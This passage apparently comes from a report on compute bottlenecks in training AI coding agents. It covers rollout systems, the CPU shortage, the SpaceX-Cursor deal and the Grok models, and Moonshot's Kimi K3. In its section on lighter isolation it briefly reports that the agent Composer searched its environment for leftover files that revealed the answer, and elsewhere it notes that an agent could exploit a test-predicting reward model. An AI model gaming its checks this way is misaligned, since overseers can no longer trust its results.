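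On a cluster with 3,840 CPU cores, this cut the time for commands and tests by a factor of 4.3 and made each training step 1.4 times as fast. If nothing else changed, commands and tests must previously have taken about 37% of each step. That is far more than Daytona's figures suggest, mainly because attempts had been queuing for CPUs that other attempts had reserved but weren't using.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

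Reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task can't calculate any advantages until the last attempt in the group ends. Suppose 16 attempts start together, each on its own chip. Fifteen take one hour and one takes four. The chips are busy for only 15 + 4 = 19 of the 16 × 4 = 64 chip-hours, so they are idle about 70% of the time unless they have other work.

Even rare stragglers can cause trouble. If 2% of attempts are very slow, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one. An update that uses 32 groups will almost certainly include a very slow attempt.

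Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QWENGYRE*, measured how long agents at Alibaba took to write an entire software repository from a description. With a 122-billion-parameter model, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average, but the slowest attempt in each group of 16 averaged 2.96 hours. About a tenth of the groups needed at least four hours. With the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, 61% of groups needed that long, under a longer time limit for each attempt.

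Asynchronous training reduces the waiting, but the training chips still have nothing to do if no group is ready.

### Lighter isolation

*SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes environments quicker to set up by replacing containers with two older Linux features that give each attempt a private directory and hide the files outside it. Most Python projects don't need their own copy of the operating system, so the system stores only a compressed copy of the code and its Python packages, typically about 100 megabytes per environment. Environments for 50,000 tasks took up 13.5 gigabytes instead of 295.

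In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, the faster of two methods cut the time to prepare an environment from 88.9 seconds to 23.6 and the average rollout from 367 seconds to 273. Both methods improved scores on SWE-bench Verified by 3.4 points.

The advantage depended on the load on each server. With 256 environments on one machine, rollouts took 551 seconds, compared with 431 for containers, because so many environments were unpacking files at once. Splitting the same load across two machines cut the time to 259 seconds, while containers still took 416.

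The method suits ordinary Python projects best. For training, the researchers kept only the roughly 20,000 tasks that worked with the default installation commands. They also warn that the isolation is too weak for untrusted code. This is a drawback for an agent like Composer, which searched its environment for leftovers that revealed the answer.

### Rollouts as a separate service

Many training systems manage environments inside the same program that updates the model. At Nvidia, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved this work to a separate service in *ProRL Agent*. The training program sends the service a task and gets back a finished attempt with a reward. One group of workers starts environments, another runs the agents and a third tests the results. A slow test suite therefore doesn't stop new environments from starting, and developers can add workers wherever a queue builds up.

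Zhang and colleagues measured three features of the service by removing them one at a time, using eight H100s and a 14-billion-parameter model:

| Version | GPU utilisation | Throughput compared with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78% | 100% |
| Without balancing work between model servers | 42% | 68% |
| Without the faster command line | 68% | 78% |
| Without cancelling attempts no longer needed | 65% | 81% |

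The faster command line cut the average time for a shell command from 0.78 to 0.42 seconds by removing a layer of software between the agent and the shell. Over 150 commands, that saves 54 seconds, almost three times the gap Daytona measured between the fastest and slowest environments. Developers could therefore save more time by fixing their own software than by switching suppliers.

These tests don't show how much separating rollouts from training helped, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the service with a system that combines the two. A combined system could include all three features. The clearest benefit of separation is that the environments can run on cheap CPU servers while the GPUs do other work.

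### Moving chips between generation and training

QwenGyre addresses stragglers by dividing the GPUs into cells, each of which can either generate rollouts or train the model. One cell switches to training once enough attempts have finished for the other cells to handle the rest and enough complete groups are ready to learn from. The agents keep working during the switch, and the system sends their next requests to another cell.

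With the 122-billion-parameter model, for example, there were eight cells, each able to run 144 attempts at once. The first cell could be switched to training once no more than 7 × 144 = 1,008 attempts remained, including those in the queue. More cells were switched as the number fell. Each switch took 8.5 seconds on average, which is negligible when attempts last hours.

The researchers compared three ways of using the same number of chips to train Qwen 3.8:

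| Arrangement | Hours for 48 updates |
|---|---|
| Asynchronous, with separate chips for rollouts and training | 134.6 |
| All chips alternate between rollouts and training | 91.5 |
| QwenGyre | 75.4 |

QwenGyre was 1.78 times as fast as the asynchronous arrangement, but the older method of having all the chips alternate would have saved nearly three-quarters as much time. QwenGyre was only 1.21 times as fast as that method, probably because so many attempts ran close to the time limit that few chips became free early. The model's training scores were similar under all three arrangements, and its score on the repository-writing benchmark rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

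On the smaller model, the improvement over the asynchronous arrangement ranged from 1.38 to 1.57 times across three kinds of task. A better fixed split of chips between training and rollouts isn't an easy substitute. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues moved half of the training chips to rollouts, the run became 7.7% slower, because attempts tended to finish in bursts and the smaller training group took longer to work through each one.

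### A disclosed budget for computer-use agents

Companies rarely publish the full cost of a large run, but *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports it for agents that operate desktop and web applications through screenshots. Like coding agents, these agents need a working computer for every attempt.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 35 billion | 397 billion |
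| H200 GPUs | 192 | 512 |
| Time for 1,000 updates | about 5 days | about 5 days |
| GPU-hours | 23,040 | 61,440 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $46,000 | about $123,000 |
| Score on OSWorld-Verified, before and after | 54.5% → 62.1% | 62.2% → 72.6% |

Half of the GPUs generated rollouts and half trained the model. Rollouts accounted for most of the cost, and the training GPUs were comparatively idle while they waited for rollouts to finish. According to the paper, rollout latency was not the bottleneck. This is hard to reconcile with idle training GPUs unless it refers only to the virtual machines. The 2,000 virtual machines were in use more than 75% of the time. Running them for five days takes 240,000 machine-hours, about four for every GPU-hour in the larger run. Alibaba's *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports the same budget for a 397-billion-parameter model, with the virtual machines on separate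 cloud servers.

The system started 20 attempts at each task and kept the first 16 valid ones, so that it didn't have to wait for slow or failed ones. This design discards up to a fifth of the work. Training also made later attempts 33% to 45% shorter with no loss in performance, because the agent learned to combine predictable actions, such as typing text and then pressing a key, in a single turn. The developers hadn't set out to reward this.

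Splitting the chips evenly between rollouts and training was probably wasteful if the training chips were often idle. A system like QwenGyre could have put some of the idle chips to use, but Wang, Lu and colleagues don't report the idle time needed to estimate the saving.

### Predicting the test results

A more radical way to save CPU time is to skip the tests. SERA could do this because its student only imitated a teacher, but reinforcement learning needs a reward. *SWE-World* (2026) uses a language model as a "virtual test runner". The model reads the agent's code changes and the tests, writes a predicted test report, and then predicts whether the solution passes.

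Predicting test results instead of running the tests is attractive for software that is hard to install, but it saves little time on ordinary tasks. In Yuan and colleagues' container runs, calculating the reward took 15 seconds after an average rollout of 367 seconds, so eliminating that step would save about 4% of the total time. Prediction would also replace cheap CPU time with scarce GPU time, because the predictor is a language model. It could be more worthwhile for large projects, where a full test suite may run for several minutes.

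Errors are a bigger problem. Suppose 20% of attempts are correct and the predictor is right 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect solutions. Out of every 100 attempts, it would accept 18 of the 20 correct solutions and 8 of the 80 incorrect ones, so almost a third of the rewards would go to wrong answers. Reinforcement learning would make this worse if the agent found a kind of mistake that the predictor usually missed.

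*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends basing rewards on real execution wherever this takes little compute, and checking rewards from AI feedback against execution results. Predicting test results is therefore more useful for reducing the number of tests run than for replacing them.

### Ordinary processors in short supply

CPUs became harder to buy in 2026. In June, *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributed the rise in demand to AI agents. In July, *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (James, 2026) described reports that server CPU prices had risen by more than 40%. The deals reportedly guaranteed purchase volumes for about a year but did not fix prices. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) compared the deals to commitments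 that buyers had previously made only for the scarcest components.

The shortage continued into the autumn. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand* that Intel failed to meet demand in the third quarter despite its fastest data-centre revenue growth in 15 years. Martin names AI agents as one big driver. But agents working for customers also need CPUs, and none of these reports separates their demand from the demand for training.

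Buying more cores doesn't solve every problem. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) found that a single agent's tasks depend most on how fast each core runs. It also found that agents running side by side began to slow one another down once four were sharing four cores.

Higher CPU prices are a minor problem for developers training agents, because GPUs make up most of the cost. A CPU shortage is more serious because it may force a company to leave its GPUs idle. Long-term contracts favour large buyers who can commit to a volume in advance.

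### How much is scarcity and how much is waste

A speed-up of *s* on the same chips means that the old system wasted a share of its chip time equal to

*waste* = 1 − 1/*s*

This gives 17% for QwenGyre compared with alternating chips, 29% for Xiaomi's CPU scheduler and 44% for QwenGyre compared with the asynchronous arrangement. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) reports a larger difference in GPU utilisation, 93.2% with its own training system and 45.2% with veRL, a widely used open system. The higher utilisation doesn't necessarily mean twice as much useful work, since a chip can count as busy while it waits for data from memory.

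The savings can't be added together, because several of these methods remove the same idle time. The developers also chose the systems they compared their own with, which may inflate the reported savings. Better engineering probably could save a typical developer between a fifth and a half of its GPU time. Most of the remaining time goes to generating tokens, which faster environments can't speed up.

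Under the definition of a compute bottleneck, a developer that hasn't done this work is short of engineering rather than compute, so more chips are probably the wrong purchase. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 512 GPUs for a year costs about $9 million. Making them 1.4 times as productive is worth about 205 extra GPUs, or $3.6 million a year, which would pay for a team of engineers.

The engineering work gives only a one-time gain, though. Even doubling the output of every chip is small compared with the twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning between two versions of Composer. Nvidia has released ProRL Agent as open source and Yuan and colleagues have published their code, so rivals can catch up on much of the engineering within a year, after which the company with more chips is ahead again.

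## SpaceX and Cursor: what a large increase in computation bought

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had absorbed his AI company xAI earlier that year and now calls it SpaceXAI. Cursor wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had "been bottlenecked by compute". The partnership would let it train on Colossus, xAI's group of data centres in and around Memphis.

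Outsiders rarely see what happens when a shortage of computation ends. In this case they can follow the results across several models, although the deal changed much more than the number of chips.

### What each side lacked

SpaceX began with an option to buy Cursor later in the year for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion instead. It decided on 16 June to buy Cursor entirely with shares, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August.

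xAI had plenty of hardware. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts its clusters at more than 700,000 GPUs. But Musk admitted in 2026 that xAI had fallen behind on coding, as The Next Web's *Musk's SpaceXAI ships 'Opus-class' Grok 4.5 to undercut OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts. kwokchain's *Cursor and SpaceX*, an analysis of the April agreement, describes a laboratory that kept losing its heads of research and had neither the data nor the harness to build a coding agent from nothing. It suggests that xAI's computing was so cheap partly because nobody was using it.

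Cursor had the opposite problem. It had annual revenue of about $2 billion and many records from people using its product, but Claude Code and Codex had overtaken it. Its alternative to the SpaceX deal was to raise $2 billion from investors, which kwokchain thought would still leave it far behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

Yet $2 billion buys a lot of training. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would rent about 114,000 H100s for a year. SpaceXAI has not published the number of active parameters in Grok 4.5, the first joint model, but if it has 100 billion and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the 6*N* rule. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 12.5 million H100-hours, which would cost $25 million.

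So Cursor could probably have paid for one large training run. Failed experiments and service to customers would have used much more computation, and a much larger cluster was hard to find, as Cursor's hosting partner said. Colossus offered one, along with a company experienced in pretraining, which Cursor was only beginning to attempt on its own.

### Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. SpaceXAI pretrained the model itself, whereas Composer had started from a Chinese open-weight model. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) reports that training used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips.

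Much of this work probably didn't depend on Cursor. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a pretraining data cutoff of January 2026, three months before the partnership. Coinlive reports that Musk said the new base model was already performing very well without Cursor's data. He credited cleaner data, better training methods, greater size and a design suited to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

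Grok 4.5 was then trained on Cursor's data, a stage Musk called supplementary training in a post collected by Backlist. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes trillions of tokens that recorded how developers worked with agents and how the agents used their tools. For Composer, Cursor had turned billions of tokens of customer sessions into rewards, whereas Grok learned directly from the examples in this much larger collection. Such records accounted for most of the gain in Nvidia's experiments with continued pretraining, so Cursor's may have been very valuable, but neither SpaceX nor Cursor has published a version of Grok 4.5 trained without them.

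For reinforcement learning, the developers needed tasks that even the best models failed. An engineer specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the training environment. Cursor says that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. A shortage of tasks is therefore partly a shortage of computation, because a developer with spare chips can use them to make tasks, though it still needs engineers who can specify good ones.

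Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.5 at 76 on its Coding Agent Index. That put it level with GPT-5.5 and just below Claude Fable 5, with each model in its own company's harness. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) also gives the cost and the number of tokens used, from which the last column follows:

| Agent | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Average cost per million tokens |
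|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | $2.49 | 1.9 million | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | $5.07 | 6.2 million | $0.82 |
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | $11.80 | 7.2 million | $1.64 |

SpaceXAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok cost less per task than GPT-5.5 because it used less than a third as many tokens, not because of SpaceX's cheap computing. Grok cost more per token than GPT-5.5 on these tasks, probably because more of GPT-5.5's tokens were cached text charged at a discount. Cursor had already trained Composer to avoid needless effort, and Grok may have been trained in a similar way.

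Grok 4.5's harness, the software around the model, also seems to have contributed to its performance. On the first version of Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, where each model used its own company's harness, Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 55.8%. On version 1.1, where every model used the same simple harness, Grok fell to 53.0%, while Opus rose to 59.8% and the other two models tested on both versions also rose. The benchmark itself changed between versions too, so the harness may not account for all of the difference.

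Cursor left out Grok 4.5's CursorBench score because an old copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally gone into the training data, which gave the model an unfair advantage. A month later, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) listed a CursorBench score of 66.7% for Grok 4.5 without repeating Cursor's warning about the training data.

A smaller test by a single developer produced broadly similar results. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) placed Grok 4.5 in its top tier, which no earlier Grok model had reached. But by 17 July, nine days after Grok 4.5's release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the Coding Agent Index with a score of 80 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

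### Grok 4.6 and 4.7

Grok 4.6 followed five weeks later. It had a longer round of supplementary training than Grok 4.5, with an improved optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes). SpaceXAI also had Grok 4.5 write new demonstrations for fine-tuning, used other models to filter out the bad demonstrations, and then ran reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. SpaceXAI doesn't mention a new base model, so Grok 4.6 probably had the same one as Grok 4.5.

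Grok 4.7, released on 21 September, did have a new, larger base model. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours. The price per token stayed the same for all three models.

| | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 July | 12 August | 21 September |
| Base model | 1.5 trillion parameters | probably the same | larger, size unpublished |
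| DeepSWE v1.1 | 53.0% | 65.9% | 71.0% |
| Best rival in SpaceXAI's comparison | 70.0% | 73% | 72.7% |

The gap on this benchmark shrank from 17 points to less than two in under eleven weeks. The September figure makes Grok look a little better than it should, because SpaceXAI compared its coding scores with GPT-5.6 Sol rather than OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, which appears elsewhere in the same announcement.

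Grok compares less well with its rivals on longer tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work lasting several hours, Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%. On CursorBench 4.0 the scores were 46.3% and 51.8%. Grok 4.5 had beaten its rivals on SWE-Marathon, with 29.0% to Opus 4.8's 26.0%, but that benchmark has only 20 projects, so its three-point lead amounts to less than one project.

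Grok 4.6 came close to the leading models in independent tests in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, a broader measure than the coding index. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61, Fable 5 scored 62 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. The gap with Opus 5 was wider on coding tasks from Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework. Grok 4.6 completed 52 of 63 runs, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol, while Opus 5 completed 58.

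The most useful comparison for Cursor is with its own earlier agent, Composer 2.5, which scores 27.7% on CursorBench 4.0, 18.6 points below Grok 4.7. The improvement looks much smaller on shorter tasks. Composer was two points behind GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis's coding index in May, and Grok 4.5 was level with GPT-5.5 on the July edition. This fits the earlier evidence that long tasks need far more computation, though Cursor also changed the base model.

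The gain was expensive for users. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives an average cost of $10.19 per task on CursorBench 4.1 at the highest effort setting. Composer's tasks cost $0.68 on the slightly earlier version 4.0. Grok 4.7 was expensive to use despite its low price per token because it took 110 steps per task.

### The delay of Grok 4.8

In September, Musk said that Grok 4.7 was about as good as Opus 5.0, but not as good as the newer Opus 5.1. He also expected Grok 4.8, which has 2.5 trillion parameters, to finish training that week, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese report on his posts.

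Eight weeks later, on 10 November, Musk announced that Grok 4.8 had entered reinforcement learning. For Grok 4.5, he had expected that stage to begin only a few days after base training ended. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), one reason Musk gave for the slower development was that SpaceXAI had replaced its reinforcement learning and inference software with new systems written in C and C++. The company had also extensively revised its fine-tuning data.

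On the same day, Musk said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5, the next major model, could overtake Opus 5.5 within months. Grok 4.8 was unfinished, and reinforcement learning was still raising its scores, but Musk had every reason to judge it generously. Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) reported that Grok 4.8 was still in beta at the end of November, with no public price or benchmark results.

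A software rewrite can be a sensible investment, because even a modest gain in efficiency is worth a great deal across hundreds of thousands of chips. In the short term, however, the rewrite left SpaceXAI waiting for working software, and more chips would not have helped much.

### What changed besides computation

A clean experiment would take one developer, give it more chips and leave everything else alone. The deal did something different to each company:

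| | Cursor | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | access to many more | already had more than 700,000 |
| Base model | from Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion parameters, to a jointly trained model with 1.5 trillion | from 0.5 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion |
| Usage data | already had it | gained trillions of tokens |
| Staff | gained colleagues with pretraining experience | gained Cursor's researchers |
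| Methods | larger runs on longer tasks | gained Cursor's methods for training agents |

A month before the deal, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg left Cursor for xAI to build up its work on coding, as kwokchain notes.

The increase in computation was probably large, but nobody outside the companies can say how large. Cursor's head of research for Composer 2 said in May that it had tens of thousands of GPUs, and Grok 4.5 also trained on tens of thousands. But the GB300 is newer and faster than most chips available to rent, and Cursor may have used only a fraction of its own chips for any one run.

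xAI's side of the table is more informative because chips were what it needed least. If "tens of thousands" means fewer than 100,000, Grok 4.5 trained on less than a seventh of the GPUs that Sacra counts. xAI had the chips before April and still had a weak coding model. The joint model then arrived with a better base, Cursor's data and Cursor's people, and it scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the Intelligence Index.

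Usage data and computation may be complements, which means that having more of one raises the value of adding the other. In symbols, if *S*(*C*, *D*) is an agent's score with computation *C* and usage data *D*, they are complements when

*S*(many chips, much data) − *S*(few chips, much data) > *S*(many chips, little data) − *S*(few chips, little data)

Composer 2.5 is the case with few chips and a lot of data, Grok 4.3 is the case with many chips and little data, and Grok 4.5 is the case with both. Testing the inequality also requires a comparable developer with neither, and there isn't one. Without that comparison, Grok 4.5's higher score could mean that data and chips make each other more useful or only that each helps on its own.

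There is still a good practical reason to expect user data and computation to complement each other. Records of user sessions show what developers want, but a small base model can learn only so much from them, and turning them into long practice tasks takes many rollouts. A company with a large cluster but no users has to guess what people will ask for, and users are hard to get quickly. 凤凰网's *马斯克出手整合AI编程业务* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites SpaceX's accounts as showing that Cursor's revenue was $608 million between the closing date and the end of September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year and more than twice its rate in April. On 1 December, Beijing time, SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build and combined it with its own coding agent.

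### If computation alone had been the bottleneck

Before its deal with Cursor, xAI had plenty of computation but didn't have one of the best coding models. This is the strongest evidence in the case that computation wasn't the only thing holding back coding agents, and it doesn't depend on separating the effects of the deal.

The larger gains should also have come with the larger increases in scale. On the Intelligence Index they roughly did. Grok 4.5, with a base model three times the size of Grok 4.3's, gained 16 points, and Grok 4.6 added five. On DeepSWE v1.1 the smaller increase in scale came with the larger gain. Grok 4.5 gained nine points over Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.6 gained about 13 more in five weeks, probably on the same base. Some of those 13 points may still have come from scale, because the longer supplementary training took more computation. But Grok 4.6 also had a changed optimizer,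 regenerated demonstrations and new tasks, which are improvements in method and data.

The owner of the most chips should also have taken the lead eventually. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (2026) reports that Cursor claimed access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" when the purchase closed. Three months later, Musk conceded that the company's next model trailed Anthropic's. It may be too early to judge this prediction, because a new base model takes months to plan and train, and SpaceX intends to add 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027. If Grok 5 overtakes its rivals and stays ahead, the hardware will be part of the reason.

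None of this refutes Cursor's original statement. A company with good data, capable researchers and too few chips can be short of computation even if its new partner isn't. Cursor's rapid progress on long tasks after April is consistent with such a shortage. In July, Cursor promised to keep releasing models of Composer 2.5's size. A future Composer with the same base, data and methods but several times as much reinforcement learning would be a much fairer test of the statement than any of the Grok models.

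The case suggests that a lead based on hardware or data alone can shrink quickly. About four months after the partnership began, SpaceXAI had gone from well behind the best model on the Intelligence Index to within two points of it. Few companies could do the same, because it took one of the world's largest computing clusters and a $60 billion acquisition.

### The data centre that SpaceX rented out

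While Cursor was looking for chips, SpaceX was renting some of its own to a competitor. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX close to $45 billion for computing, or about $15 billion a year. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the lease on Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, at $1.25 billion a month, which matches the total if the contract lasts three years.

Constantin cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok. The company wanted to connect the site with two other campuses more than ten miles away, but data took too long to travel between them. The network equipment was ageing, and the site contained several generations of Nvidia chips. The newer facilities, including Colossus 2, use only Blackwell chips.

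Mixing older and faster chips can waste capacity because, in ordinary training, every chip must finish its share of a step before the next step can start. Suppose a cluster has 100 chips of an older type and 100 that are twice as fast. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast chips sit idle for half of each step. The cluster then does the work of 200 older chips when it could do the work of 300, wasting a third of its capacity. Giving the faster chips more work solves this in theory, but it complicates memory use and communication. The number of GPUs a company has is therefore a poor measure of how large a model it can train.

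These problems matter much less for rollouts, which Cursor had already spread across several sites for Composer, so Colossus 1 could in principle have generated rollouts for Grok. Perhaps SpaceX didn't yet have the software, or preferred the money. Either explanation is evidence that computation wasn't xAI's bottleneck. If xAI's results had depended mainly on more computation, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep the site, but it valued the rollouts at less than $1.25 billion a month.

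Anthropic must be paying well above $2 per GPU-hour for the capacity, unless the contract covers other services too. At $2 per GPU-hour, $1.25 billion would rent about 856,000 chips for a month, which is more than Sacra counts in all of xAI's clusters.

SpaceX may become less willing to rent out its chips. Google also leases capacity from it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that SpaceXAI may have to choose between its own models and this income as its needs grow. For now, renting to Anthropic helps pay for SpaceX's models but also helps Anthropic compete with them. A large cluster gives its owner an advantage over rival developers only if the owner can use the chips better than they can, or can afford not to rent them out.

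## Moonshot AI: competing with restricted access to chips

Unlike SpaceX, which had chips to rent out, Moonshot AI has had to look for them abroad. Moonshot, whose Kimi K2.5 was the base for Cursor's Composer, is a Chinese company, and US rules bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to Chinese companies. Yet on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

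If Moonshot managed this with much less computation than its rivals, good methods can substitute for a large amount of computation. Its success is much weaker evidence that a lab can do without American chips and models if Moonshot depended on renting those chips and copying those models.

### Four models in fifteen months

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the first of these models, describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens, then using a large pipeline to synthesise agent data, and reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) added images and a feature called Agent Swarm, in which the model splits a task into parts and works on them in parallel. This saves time but not necessarily computation. K3 was a much larger model, and K3.1 Pro was K3 with further training.

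| | K2 | K2.5 | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2025 | early 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 32 billion | 104 billion | same base as K3 |
| A coding result from Moonshot | 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified | 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual | 67.5% on DeepSWE (Datacurve's benchmark) | 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |

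The last row doesn't show a decline, because the benchmarks are different and the later ones are harder.

Moonshot disclosed enough about K2 to estimate its pretraining compute. By the 6*N* rule, pretraining took 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.1 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, which would cost about $4 million at $2 per hour. With the same number of tokens, K3 would have taken about 6.7 million hours, which 3,100 H100s could finish in three months. The real figure may be several times higher, because large sparse models often run below 40% of peak speed and K3 may have trained on more text. Even so, one pretraining run would need only a small fraction of the 700,000 GPUs that Sacra counts at xAI. Failed experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers require additional compute.

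### Savings from the model's design

The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) states that K3's methods reach the same pretraining loss as K2's with about 2.5 times less computation. Moonshot credits the architecture, data and training recipe together, so outsiders can't divide the gain exactly, but the report's details give some idea of what each part contributed.

A sparse model does much less arithmetic per token than an ordinary model of the same size. K2 does about as much as Qwen3-32B, the starting point for DeepSWE and SERA-32B, but has more than thirty times as many parameters. K3's sparse layers are sparser than K2's, sending each token to 16 of 896 experts rather than 8 of 384. But the share of all parameters used for each token rose from 3.1% in K2 to 3.7% in K3, so extra sparsity probably explains little of K3's gain over K2.

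Sparse models still need a lot of memory. At four bits each, K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running it on at least 64 connected chips. The experts also receive uneven amounts of work. If the busiest chip gets 50% more tokens than average, the other chips have to wait for it, which wastes a third of the cluster's capacity. Moonshot's software copies overloaded experts onto less busy chips so every chip processes the same number of tokens.

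K2's optimiser, MuonClip, builds on an existing one called Muon, which helps a model learn more from each token. At this scale, Muon could let the scores that attention uses to compare tokens grow until training became unstable, so MuonClip limits them. K2 had no loss spikes during pretraining. These are sudden jumps in error that can force a developer to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the work. The computation saved is hard to measure because it depends on how many spikes would otherwise have occurred.

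The changes to attention matter most for agents. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that K2 has 64 attention heads, while DeepSeek-V3 has 128. Doubling K2's heads would have lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but would have increased the computation needed to generate text at a context of 128,000 tokens by 83%.

K3 went further with a new kind of layer, Kimi Delta Attention. Each head in these layers stores a fixed-size table of numbers instead of a cache that grows with every token. For every token, the head fades the old contents, removes what the table already holds under a similar key and writes the new information. This loses some detail, so K3 keeps full attention in 24 of its 93 layers.

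The layer sizes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* imply that a rollout of 100,000 tokens needs about 3.0 gigabytes of cache. It would need 10.7 gigabytes if every layer used full attention of the same compressed type. The same memory can therefore hold about 3.6 times as many rollouts, which eases the memory limit that makes long rollouts slow to generate. Below about 2,900 tokens, the new design uses more memory than full attention would, so it helps coding agents more than short chats.

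### Faster rollouts and more places to practise

Reinforcement learning for K3 produced nine models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then distilled them into one. The student made its own attempts, and the matching teacher scored every token the student wrote:

*reward* = log(π_teacher / π_student)

Here π is the probability that each model gives to the token, and a cap limits extreme values. If the student gives a token 30%, the reward is +0.69 when the teacher gives it 60% and −1.10 when the teacher gives it 10%. The teachers were Moonshot's own models, so it also had to pay to train them.

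Moonshot paused generation once a set share of the attempts had finished and continued the rest in the next round, so long attempts didn't hold up every update. Together with the smaller caches, this kept experiments on million-token contexts within a few hundred GPUs. That is a small cluster for such long contexts, though the figure doesn't cover the whole of K3's training.

Each attempt ran in a small virtual machine that Moonshot's software could save in 133 milliseconds and resume in 49. A paused machine uses no CPU time or memory, which is valuable because a machine can spend about 98% of its lifetime waiting for the model. The software can also copy a finished machine, so the tests run on the copy and leave the original unchanged.

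Training and evaluation used 51 million of these machines, created from 1.5 million disk images. If each machine hosted one rollout, and each rollout took four GPU-minutes as Beam's did, the rollouts would have taken 3.4 million GPU-hours in total, about half of the pretraining estimate. The figure would be higher because K3 has over four times as many active parameters as Beam, but any machines that only checked finished work would lower it.

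The least certain part is how much computation the synthetic tasks saved. The 2.5-fold gain is based on pretraining loss, so it excludes any benefit from better practice. Still, the 1.5 million disk images suggest a huge variety of tasks, even if many shared a codebase. He and colleagues found that new environments helped a coding agent more than extra attempts did. Moonshot also varied the harness, using its own Kimi Code and configurations that resembled Claude Code and Codex. This may be why K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE in Kimi Code and 67.3% in the benchmark's simple harness, whereas Grok 4.5 appeared to depend much more on its own software.

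### More reinforcement learning on the same base

K3.1 Pro comes closer than most releases to testing the effect of added computation. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the same base model with substantially more reinforcement learning, run jointly across hundreds of task domains. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

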